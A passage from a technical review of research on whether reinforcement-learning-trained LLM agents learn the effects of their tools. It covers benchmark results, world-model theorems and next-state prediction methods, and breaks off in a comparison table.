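The agent didn't learn much about searching either. Neither the untrained model nor the one trained by reinforcement learning benefited from more than two rounds. Zhai and colleagues also found that, in the trained agent's successful rollouts, the untrained model predicted the search queries better than the reasoning about the results. An experiment that swapped the two models' searches and reasoning gave differences too small to distinguish from noise. The agent seems to have mostly learned to draw better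 conclusions from what the search returned. The study used one 7-billion-parameter model, one retrieval tool and 200 training problems, so it can't show whether larger agents with more varied tools would learn the same way.

A much larger gain comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent writes and runs code to complete tasks. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model there with an outcome reward and no example rollouts. Its success rate rose by more than 50 points, to 86.9% on the normal test and 67.6% on a harder one. Pu and colleagues argue that training expanded what the model could do, and that earlier work missed this because it sampled too few attempts at each task. For a task with success rate $p$, the probability that a group of $n$ attempts is informative, meaning that it contains both successes and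 failures, is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

At a 5% success rate, a group of 8 is informative 34% of the time and a group of 32 is informative 81% of the time. This explains how training can turn a rare success into a common one, and why dropping the hardest tasks is a mistake. But if $p$ is zero, $P$ is zero however large the group. The model must then find a solution by chance or carry over something it learned from other tasks. A gain of fifty points is too large to dismiss as minor refinement, and a model that has done weeks of simulated work in the same apps may well have learned what some of their functions do. The success rate alone can't confirm this, because better planning and more careful coding would also raise it.

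In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from office work, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's successful rollouts, then used reinforcement learning on 343 tasks. On the benchmark ClawEval, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 21.7% to 31.7%. The share solved in at least one attempt rose less, from 52.1% to 55.9%, so most of the gain was in reliability.

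### When the format hides the ability

That result came from a simple loop in which the model reasons and calls tools. With Codex, a more elaborate program for running agents, the share of ClawEval tasks the same model solved at least once in three attempts rose much more, from 35.4% to 51.5%. The tasks and the office services behind them were the same, so the extra improvement must have come from how the model worked with Codex.

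Yu and colleagues also trained two models on the same tasks, one using only ZeroClaw, a lightweight program of the same kind, and the other using ZeroClaw, Codex and OpenClaw. When tested under Codex, the first model beat the untrained model by 4.6 points and the second beat it by 20.3. If training had mainly taught the models what the services do, the first model should have kept most of its gain under Codex. Either it had learned less about the services than its ZeroClaw score suggested, or it couldn't apply that knowledge through an unfamiliar interface.

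In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of the second possibility. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on tasks that need several tool calls. The models use special control tokens to open a call, close it and end a turn. During reinforcement learning, these tokens became too probable. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fragments of tool calls first appeared in ordinary replies. Later, the model would open a call and immediately end its turn, and its score fell from 3.5% to zero.

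Hao and colleagues then tested versions of this model on ACEBench, which has tools that were not in the model's training. They tried both the call format from training and ACEBench's own.

| Training | Score in the trained format | Score in ACEBench's format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.1 | 0.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model appears to have lost all ability to use tools when tested in the trained format, but it does nearly as well as before in the other format. The training damaged the control tokens and left the ability intact. Supervised fine-tuning instead tied the model so closely to the trained format that it scored zero in the other one. In both cases, a score from only one format would have been misleading.

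However, the model's score of 24.75 was still slightly below its untrained score, so reinforcement learning had hidden a skill the model already had without adding a new one. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, partly on written critiques of the model's own rollouts, prevented the collapse and raised the score on the original tasks to 25.75%. Some of that improvement must be the model learning to keep its calls well formed. The two models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may be less prone to collapse, but the experiment shows that formatting alone can raise or lower a score.

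Agents can also rely too heavily on specific action names. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes fine-tuned agents that kept calling old names such as "click" after the researchers had changed them, even though the agents had a list of valid actions and received repeated corrections from the environment.

### Habits that work without knowing the tool

Counting what agents do before and after training gives more direct evidence than scores. Yu and colleagues compared 100 rollouts from before reinforcement learning with 100 from after it. Under ZeroClaw, calls to the shell, a general-purpose command line, fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls, and from 13.2% to 5.6% in successful rollouts. The agent instead called tools made for particular services.

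The agent did change how it chose its tools, and it may have learned which tool does which job. But the names and descriptions of dedicated tools usually reveal their purpose, so a general preference for them over the shell would have produced the same numbers.

Under Codex, the agent more often read back its own writes. Yu and colleagues counted a write as verified if the agent later read from the same service, for example by listing the tasks after creating one. This good habit could teach an agent about effects it didn't expect, but a sensible agent would also do this if it didn't know whether its calls worked. Reading from the same service also reveals only some of a tool's effects. Checking the calendar, for instance, won't reveal the emails that "cancel" sends.

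Error recovery also improved, but it remained the weakest of the five abilities that Yu and colleagues measured. They define error recovery as the share of rollouts the agent completes successfully, among those with at least one failed command. This is close to a test of whether the agent knows what its tools do, because an agent that understands why a call failed should be better at choosing the next one. However, the agent can't fix the causes of some failures, and the hardest tasks probably produce the most failed commands, so a low score isn't purely due to a lack of understanding.

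Researchers at Apple had earlier made similar counts on AppWorld, in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025). After training, their agent:

- consulted the documentation about 60% more often;
- used "assuming" and similar words about 30 times less often;
- used "dummy" placeholder values about 6 times less often;
- gave up after a failed call about 3 times less often;
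- submitted several blocks of code at once, without waiting for the first result, about 6 times less often.

The last two changes make the agent more responsive to execution feedback. The result on giving up can be consistent with the weak error recovery that Yu and colleagues found, because the Apple team counted whether the agent kept trying, while Yu and colleagues counted whether it eventually succeeded. An agent can learn from a reward to keep trying without learning what caused the error.

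The increase in reading documentation is the most informative of these counts. An agent that had learned an app's functions thoroughly would have less reason to look them up. This agent learned to look up information when it needed it, which is often better than remembering, because documentation can change after training ends. But the agent then depends on what the documentation covers. For example, it wouldn't learn from Microsoft's page on "cancel" whether a second call sends a second message.

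AppWorld is a better environment than most for learning what tool calls change. The Apple team's reward was the share of unit tests that the agent passed, and these tests also check for changes that the task didn't require. An agent can therefore lose reward for sending an unwanted message. But it could learn to avoid such effects by being generally cautious, by reading the documentation first, or by learning which calls tend to lower its reward without being able to predict what they change.

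None of the habits in either set of counts is specific to one tool. Consulting documentation, waiting for results, checking writes and trying again would help an agent with almost any software, which is probably why training reinforces them. An agent can do all of these without predicting what a call will do. A change in behavior that depended on a particular tool's effects would be better evidence that the agent knows what the tool does. For example, an agent might begin to check the guest list before using "cancel", but not before using a tool that only hides an event from the user's own view. General caution can't explain that difference, but a rule learned from the tools' names might, so a test would also have to change the names or the effects.

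The lack of such evidence doesn't show that the agents failed to learn the tools' effects, since these studies were mostly designed to measure other things. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some learning, because a theorem shows that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of its environment.

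## When does success at tasks require knowing what tools do?

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't succeed at a wide enough range of goals without a model of its environment. The model is an estimate of the probability of each next state after each action, including actions that use tools. An agent that succeeds at such a range of goals must therefore have a model of what its tools do, but the goals an agent meets in training may not be varied enough for the theorem to apply.

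### The theorem

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state at every step and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of requirements, each requiring some state or action to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. The goal's depth is the number of requirements. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, such as fixing a broken machine or finding an engineer, in which case its depth is the length of the longest sequence.

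The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. It must meet this standard for every goal up to some depth. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability, with an error that satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1} \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{1-\delta}}.$$

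Here $p$ is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate. The maximum depth is $n$, which must be more than 1, and the failure rate is $\delta$. For an action that works 70% of the time, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Failure rate | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.020 |
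| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.048 | 0.015 |

Deeper goals tighten this bound much more than fewer failures do. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on deep enough goals. Richens and colleagues prove that when failures are rare and goals are deep, the error shrinks roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$, so reducing failures helps more in this case.

The bound is weak for rare outcomes. If a payment service fails once in a hundred calls, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 21 can be off by 0.033. That is more than three times the true probability, so the agent could act as if the service never failed.

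### How choices reveal the model

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a booking tool secures a room 70% of the time, and a researcher wants to know what the agent expects without asking it. The researcher sets a goal with two alternatives:

- press the left button, then try the tool ten times and get a room at most $k$ times;
- press the right button, then try the tool ten times and get a room more than $k$ times.

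The agent returns to the same starting state before each attempt. Its first press commits it to one alternative, and nothing it does later changes the odds, so it can only do well by choosing the more likely one. With $k = 6$, the chance of getting at most six rooms is 35%, so the best agent presses right. With $k = 7$, the chance of getting at most seven is 62%, so it presses left. The researcher raises $k$ from zero, notes that the agent switches at seven, and divides seven by ten to get an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from six to eight, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt has two requirements, reaching the starting state and then getting an outcome, and the button press adds one more.

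Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition rule from the agent's choices, without access to its weights. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error at a depth setting of 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as they increased the agents' experience from 500 steps to 10,000. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model, not whether other kinds of agent develop one. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only that the agent do well on average across the betting goals.

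Many tool effects involve no chance. For example, "cancel" either notifies the attendees or it doesn't, so the true probability is 0 or 1 and the bound on the error is zero. A single attempt shows why. Suppose the agent succeeds if it presses left and cancelling a meeting sends the attendees a message, or if it presses right and cancelling sends no message. If the tool always sends the message, pressing right always fails, so an agent with a failure rate below 1 must press left.

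This single-attempt version also covers destructive tools, which the theorem itself does not. An agent can't return to the state it was in before sending an email, so it can't make ten attempts from that state, but it can make one.

### One-step goals and single rewards

The argument fails for agents that optimise only the immediate result. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action, even though its choices don't limit what any transition probability could be. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If all available actions are equally likely to succeed, any choice is optimal, whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%. Rewarding each call that matches a reference, as the Klear team did, is similar because the agent needs to know which call is right, not what it will do.

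An agent that maximises a single reward over the long run falls between these extremes. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much its policy reveals about its environment if all environments are equally likely beforehand. With 1,000 states and 8 actions, the optimal policy carries 3,000 bits, or three per state, which is just enough to identify the best of the eight actions. By contrast, the full transition rule, which gives the chance of each outcome for every action in every state, has about eight million probabilities. An agent trained for one narrow purpose may therefore need to know very little about what its actions do.

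### Randomness and hidden state

Agents that use tools rarely see the whole state, and they usually choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both conditions. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can achieve one half by flipping a coin between two alternatives. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, though the bound is looser. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between getting a room several times in a row and failing to get one several times in a row.

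Success can require an agent to know an environment it can't see, because the goals Cifuentes considers refer to the true state. The agent has to pick the alternative that is more likely to come true, even if it never learns the outcome. Cifuentes points out that this changes if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. With such goals, if every state looks the same, for example, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

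For tools, this is the difference between a grader that checks the attendees' mailboxes and one that checks only for the reply "202 Accepted". With the first grader, success can depend on emails that the agent never sees, so an agent that succeeds at enough such goals must know about those emails. With the second, the agent can succeed without knowing that the emails exist.

Nayebi studies agents that bet on their future observations, and shows that betting well requires memory. If two histories end in the same observation but require opposite predictions, an agent that treats them alike must get at least one wrong. For example, a user's calendar may look the same after an agent cancels a meeting as after it hides one, but attendees will write back only about the cancellation. To predict what will arrive in the inbox, the agent must remember which it did.

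### The archive tool

Suppose an "archive" tool moves a project to an archive and revokes its collaborators' access. The training tasks are to archive finished projects, count the active ones and free up storage, and none of them depends on who can open a project. One agent knows that archiving revokes access, while another believes that it only moves files. Both make the same calls, pass the same tasks and earn the same reward, so the reward cannot correct the second agent's belief.

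The theorem doesn't contradict this. Write the state as $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the project's location and $y$ is the list of people with access. Suppose that every goal concerns only $x$, and that $y$ never affects how $x$ changes. An agent that ignores $y$ will then do equally well whether or not archiving revokes access. Nobody can therefore infer from its success what it believes about access, however many tasks about project locations are added.

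Another task might require the agent to archive a project but make sure that Dana, a collaborator, can still read the final report. An agent that knows archiving revokes her access can send her a copy first. An agent that doesn't know this will fail if it archives the project and stops there, but it could still pass by checking the access list afterwards and restoring Dana's access. Because the agent can repair the damage, the task doesn't require it to know beforehand what archiving does. The theorem's goals avoid this problem by making the agent commit before it acts. A training task could avoid it too if, for example, only the project's owner could restore access and the owner was away.

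A goal can also depend on access indirectly. If Dana has to approve the report after the agent archives the project, the task will fail if Dana can't open the report, even though the instructions don't mention access. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent that can cope with enough changes to its environment must know what causes the outcome it is trying to achieve, what causes those causes, and so on. In this example, those causes include Dana's access to the report.

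An agent may also be competent without knowing much about how its calls fail. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent competent with a limited set of actions must have a model of those actions in the states where they do what the agent intends. A robot that can pick up any block within reach must know what its gripper does to those blocks, but the theorem doesn't require it to know what happens when it tries to pick up a block across the room. Similarly, an agent that always cancels its own user's meetings successfully need not know what would happen if an attendee tried to cancel one.

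A broadly competent agent must therefore have a model of the effects its goals depend on. The model's accuracy depends on how deep the goals are and how often the agent fails. The agent may or may not know about other effects.

### Knowledge from pretraining

The agent that believes archiving only moves files may be unrealistic. Before a language model is trained to use tools, it has already learned from manuals, code and users' complaints about losing access to their projects. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that learning to predict such text can implicitly teach a model how environments change, because the text describes actions and their consequences. If so, many agents may know that archiving can revoke access before they call the tool.

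This wouldn't weaken the theorem, which applies to the finished agent wherever its model came from. An agent that reliably succeeds at tasks where it must foresee the revocation has to know about it, but it may have known before the training. To show that the training taught the agent this, researchers would need to test its knowledge before and after, or use a tool whose effects no public text describes.

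Many workplace tools have effects that an agent can't see when it uses them. *World of Workflows* (2026) introduces a test built on the business platform ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. When an agent edits one record, these can change others. The frontier models tested consistently failed to predict these hidden effects and broke the tasks' constraints as a result. Models released since the start of 2026 are stronger, but pretraining can't teach a model rules that a company has never published.

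Agents may also have knowledge that they don't use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in small grid worlds described in text often represented the relevant facts more reliably than their behaviour reflected. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that a gap between knowing and doing was the main source of error in every strong system it tested. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds a similar gap in tool use. Across four models, decisions about whether to call a tool didn't match whether the model needed one in up to 54.0% of cases, and most mismatches arose when the models turned an internal judgement into an action. These studies concern facts about the current state or whether to use a tool, not side effects, but agents could plausibly fail to act on what they know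 about side effects too.

The theorem can't detect this unused knowledge because its method uses only the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a good model could still fail through poor planning, in which case their method may underestimate what the agent knows. The theorem therefore gives a minimum for the agent's knowledge. It doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

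If pretraining has already taught the agent about the revocation, training needs to get the agent to act on that knowledge. The three archive tasks don't do this either, because an agent that warns the user about the revocation earns the same reward as one that knows about it and archives the project anyway. The tasks also don't prevent the agent from losing that knowledge, which can happen when developers fine-tune a model on actions alone. To teach an agent about effects that its tasks don't test, developers need another method, such as training it to predict what its tools will return.

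## Does training agents to predict a tool's response teach them its effects?

Next-state prediction brings back into training the text that developers usually mask. The model reads what the agent has seen so far and a tool call, and learns to produce the response that came back when the call ran. For a set $D$ of recorded calls, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a),$$

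where $s$ is the text before the call, $a$ is the call and $s'$ is the text that follows. The loss needs no grader, and a failed attempt supplies as much training data as a successful one. A model trained this way on "cancel" would learn to expect an error when an attendee makes the call and "202 Accepted" when the organizer does.

Developers can train a model to predict tool responses before reinforcement learning starts, add a prediction loss during reinforcement learning, or add a reward bonus for accurate predictions. Outcome rewards alone seem to do little to improve an agent's ability to predict tool responses. *ECHO* (2026) compares terminal agents trained by reinforcement learning with and without an added loss for predicting the terminal's output. Agents trained with the added loss became much better at predicting output in a stronger model's rollouts, while reinforcement learning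 alone barely changed agents' predictions.

Training agents to predict responses can also affect how they explore. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang and colleagues compared agents fine-tuned on actions alone with agents fine-tuned on both actions and responses. After reinforcement learning, the two groups were about equally predictable in how they began a command, but the agents trained on both kept more variety in the later arguments, flags and paths. Varied calls tend to get varied responses, so these agents may see more of what a tool can do.

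### Trying what the expert did not do

Expert demonstrations mostly show calls that work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add calls that the expert didn't make. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposes several alternative actions. The researchers run each one and record what the environment returns, such as the error message after an invalid date on a flight-booking site. The model learns to predict these responses and the responses to the expert's own actions, then learns to imitate the expert. The method uses no reward and takes the same total number of training steps as imitation alone.

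The table shows success rates for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the range of gains across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The SearchQA scores measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation | Gain across three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 4.6 to 18.4 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 5.5 to 8.9 |
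| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 4.7 to 5.5 |
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 2.3 to 5.5 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| BFCLv3 (structured tool calls) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 2.6 to 4.0 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| SearchQA (web search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 0.9 to 3.3 |

Learning to predict responses helped most in WebShop, where pages change in regular ways, and least in SearchQA, where the response depends on what the search finds. The gains often persisted when the task changed, but in BFCLv3 all three models still failed more than 85% of the time when tests removed functions or arguments or lengthened the context.

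Zhang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the expert's action to each alternative, without showing it the results of the alternatives. The model scored 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, improving about half as much as it did with prediction. Learning which actions to avoid therefore helped even without the results, and seeing the results added about as much again. This comparison may overstate the advantage of prediction, because preference training was unstable and collapsed within tens of steps.

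The advantage also persisted through later reinforcement learning. On WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA, models that had first learned to predict responses outperformed models that had only imitated the expert after both were trained with the same algorithm for the same number of steps.

### Predicting the true state of a puzzle

Most of this research uses "state" to mean the text that an agent can read. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, used the simulator's own state instead. Their method, SPA, trains small models on puzzles, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The model first plays on its own, writing down the current board, a plan and the board it expects after its moves. The researchers then replace both boards with the true ones and fine-tune the model on the corrected transcripts before starting reinforcement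 learning.

With SPA, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 59.8% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 25.6% after reinforcement learning alone. But SPA also gives the model the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets, and reinforcement learning with these coordinates reached 52.7% without fine-tuning on predictions. Coordinates helped much less in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, where they raised success from 22.1% to 27.6%, while SPA reached 70.9%.

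Chen and colleagues then removed the coordinates from Sokoban to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the plan. The model scored 25.6% with a plan but no prediction, 28.9% with a prediction but no plan, and 36.3% with both. The 25.6% comes from plain reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning stage, so some of the 10.7-point difference between the plan-only score and the score with both could be due to the additional training rather than the prediction.

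Two other experiments make that explanation less likely. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same kind of transcripts but masked the boards, the fine-tuning did not improve later reinforcement learning. When they left in the model's own boards, which were often wrong, the final score was 39.2%, below the 52.7% it reached without fine-tuning. So the content of the boards mattered, but both experiments changed the current board as well as the predicted one, and the benefit may have come partly from learning to read the current position.

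Immediately after being fine-tuned to predict the next board, the model solved only 8.3% of Sokoban puzzles, about half as many as before. During reinforcement learning, its prediction accuracy rose from 31.9% to 46.6% and then mostly levelled off, but its success rate kept climbing, and it ended up solving most of the puzzles.

The model trained on Sokoban was no better at FrozenLake than an untrained one, scoring 15.9% against 17.2%. We would expect this if the model had learned how Sokoban works rather than how to reason better. All of these numbers come from single training runs.

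### Prediction during reinforcement learning

A separate prediction stage has the drawback that the agent later reaches situations it didn't meet there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, instead take prediction examples from the agent's current rollouts, at almost no extra cost. Their method, EnvRL, also trains the agent on the reverse problem, inferring which action led from one response to the next. The total loss at training step $t$ is

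$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda(t)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{infer}}\right), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

so the weight on the two extra losses falls smoothly from $\lambda_0$ to zero by the last step, $T$. The results below are success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
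|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| With prediction | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| With inferring the action | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| With both | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| With both, at constant weight | 74.2% | 62.8% |

Training on prediction alone added only 0.7 points on ALFWorld, far less than the variation between training runs. It added 7.7 points on WebShop, but training to infer the action added 9.2. The combined method does help, and it kept a lead of three to four points in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms. But the evidence for prediction itself is weaker than the headline gains of 4.6 and 10.2 points suggest.

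Learning to predict also competes with learning the task. Keeping the weight on prediction constant reduced success, and doubling its starting value removed nearly all the benefit. Wang and colleagues infer from the agent's shorter rollouts that it understands the consequences of its actions better, but an agent that had only become more decisive would also take fewer turns.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Agent*, put prediction into the reward. After each action, the agent predicts the next few responses. A program measures how much of the predicted text matches the real text and gives a score $R_{\text{pred}}$, which changes the reward for the action to

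$$R = R_{\text{task}}\,(1 + R_{\text{pred}}).$$

Role-Agent multiplies the task reward by a bonus for good predictions, so a failed rollout earns nothing for them. Removing the bonus lowered average success on ALFWorld and WebShop from 81.4% to 78.2%. Extending the predictions from 5% to 20% of the maximum rollout length did more harm, lowering the average to 69.0%, which is below the 75.9% of the algorithm that Role-Agent builds on.

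Text overlap is a crude measure of whether an agent has foreseen an effect. "Attendees notified: 12" and "Attendees notified: 0" are almost identical strings, but the difference could matter a great deal to the user. The bonus also gives more credit to successful actions with predictable responses, which may discourage an agent from trying calls it would learn from. Chen and colleagues also had poor results with a prediction bonus. Their own version of an earlier method that used one scored 44.5% on Sokoban, compared with 59.8% for SPA, and solved no Sudoku puzzles with the same model.

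### Reaching a state instead of predicting it

An agent can also learn from recorded responses by trying to reproduce them. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run a random explorer in an environment and record what it observes. They keep the observations that recur every time they replay the explorer's actions. The agent then starts where the explorer started, receives one of these observations as its target, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches matching text. This gives the agent a far wider range of goals than ordinary tasks do, and by Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent with such a wide range of goals must know its environment.

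Lei and colleagues trained agents to predict a tool's response before ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's final success rate from 86.1% to 92.0% on ALFWorld and from 49.6% to 55.5% on ScienceWorld. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.1 points on ALFWorld and 3.9 on ScienceWorld. Without the later reinforcement learning, the smaller model improved by 11 points on ALFWorld but got slightly worse on ScienceWorld.

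The agents with this preparation had more training in total, so extra practice might explain their lead. Lei and colleagues controlled for this in a further experiment. Before training the smaller model on ALFWorld, they gave it the same number of steps in ScienceWorld on either ordinary tasks or target observations. It then scored 86.9% on ALFWorld after the ordinary tasks, 89.4% after the target observations, and 86.1% after neither. The difference between the two kinds of practice is about seven games out of 274, which could be chance. If the difference is real, it can't come from knowledge specific to ALFWorld, because the extra practice was in ScienceWorld.

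Matching text also leaves hidden effects untested, since an agent can reach the same empty calendar by cancelling a meeting or by hiding it.

### From better predictions to better actions

Most of these experiments show that prediction training raises success, but not that the agent succeeds because it predicts better. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team looked for that link in an agent's reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the next response in recorded interactions, without calling any tools. When they tested it as an agent, it improved on all seven benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and its score rose from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, a set of office tasks unlike anything in the prediction training.

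The team picked out the turns in the agent's Terminal-Bench rollouts where its reasoning stated what the environment would do next. They counted each prediction as correct if it agreed in meaning with the environment's real response. Accuracy rose from 69.9% before the prediction training to 78.3% after it.

In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a Postfix mail server, which kept rejecting the list's address as an unknown user. Before the training, the agent predicted that a routing rule would be enough, because it thought Postfix chose a route before checking the recipient. It tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that Postfix would reject the address before choosing a route, so it added the address to the table of known recipients and passed the task.

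The Qwen team overstates its case when it calls the rise in accuracy direct evidence that better prediction caused the gains. The team scored each version of the model on the predictions it chose to make in its own rollouts, so the later version may have made easier ones. The team also compared the model only with an earlier version of itself, and reinforcement learning on some other hard reasoning problem might have improved both its predictions and its success. This is a serious possibility because the team found that training a model to predict only terminal output raised its scores for predicting search results and the responses of Model Context Protocol tools. Terminal output can't teach a model what those tools do, so some of the improvement must be in general skill.

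*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that prediction improves action. The agent proposes four actions at each step, and a separate model predicts the response to each one. A critic model, trained to estimate the chance of eventual success, then rates the situation that would follow each action. The agent takes the highest-rated action. On ALFWorld, Gao and colleagues kept the agent and the critic fixed and changed only how the action was chosen.

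| How the agent chooses among its four actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Critic rates responses predicted by an untrained model | 61.7% |
| Critic rates responses predicted by a trained model | 66.4% |
| Critic rates the real responses | 70.4% |

Training the predictor, with nothing else changed, raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 points, or about 13 of 274 games. The effect is modest, but it is causal evidence of a kind the other studies lack. The untrained predictor provided half of the gain over majority vote, presumably from what it had learned in pretraining. The last row reflects more than better prediction, because the real responses came with an updated list of available actions. Without that list, the real responses gave 65.3%, no better than the trained predictions.

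These ratings can also train the agent, which then acts without the predictor or the critic. One round of training raised the agent's own success from 57.1% to 65.3%, while training on majority votes left it unchanged. In the full method, WM-PPO, the predictor keeps learning from the agent's new rollouts. WM-PPO reached 87.5% on ALFWorld and 52.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 63.5% and 39.3% for standard reinforcement learning with a similar amount of real interaction. In a simpler version, freezing the predictor lowered success from 88.4% to 76.3% on ALFWorld and from 47.2% to 38.7% on ScienceWorld. The frozen predictor became less accurate on ScienceWorld as the agent changed, which is consistent with accurate predictions contributing to the agent's success.

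However, in WM-PPO, a model separate from the agent learns to predict. The agent learns to prefer actions with good consequences, but it may never represent what those consequences are. Of the four abilities, WM-PPO improves the agent's conduct and the other model's prediction.

Gao and colleagues also tested a method that adds a prediction loss to the agent's own training. It reached 85.4% on ALFWorld, close to WM-PPO, but 35.6% on ScienceWorld, slightly below standard reinforcement learning. They argue that an agent can predict a response without knowing whether success has become more likely. For example, heating a mug may produce only a short confirmation, even when the task requires a hot mug.

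### When the response leaves out the effect

The problem is worse with the calendar tool. Suppose one model treats "cancel" as emailing the attendees and another treats it as only removing the event. Both assign probability 1 to the actual reply to the organizer, "202 Accepted" with an empty body. Their loss on that call is therefore zero, the lowest possible, so further training on it cannot correct the second model.

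A later tool response, such as one showing an out-of-office reply in the organizer's inbox, could teach the model about a side effect of the cancellation if the model's input still includes the cancellation when it predicts that response. Qwen-AgentWorld's model predicts from the whole history, so it could learn such a connection. EnvRL's prediction loss uses only the current observation and action, which may no longer include the cancellation by then. Zhang and colleagues list side effects among the things their early-experience training encourages a model to learn, but each of their alternative actions runs for a single step, so their model can learn about a side effect of an alternative action only if the very next response shows it.

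The agent also has to open the inbox, which it has no reason to do if the grader checks only the calendar. Prediction training can use only the tool responses that someone's actions have produced.

Responses also contain a lot of text unrelated to the tool's effects. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang and colleagues note that every response in their terminal data opens with "New Terminal Output:", so a model can reduce its loss a little by learning that phrase. *Antares* (2026), a report on models that search code for security flaws, found that training a model to predict the exact output prepared it less well than training it with a loss on its internal representation of that output. The report attributes this to directory listings and file contents being specific to each repository.

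An agent can know a tool's effects and still predict its responses badly. Gao and colleagues' predictor was exactly right on 99.7% of responses that followed from what the agent had already seen, but on only 26% of those that revealed new objects. A model may know what opening a drawer does without knowing what is in it. Prediction accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove whether an agent knows a tool's effects, since an agent could also predict "202 Accepted" correctly without knowing them.

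The methods differ in what they train a model to predict and in how well they connect prediction to action.

| Method | What the model predicts | Evidence that better prediction improved action |
|---|---|---|
| Early experience, by Zhang and colleagues | Text of the next response | Indirect: seeing results helped more than knowing which actions to avoid |
| SPA, by Chen and colleagues | The simulator's true state | Fairly strong: true boards helped and false ones did harm |
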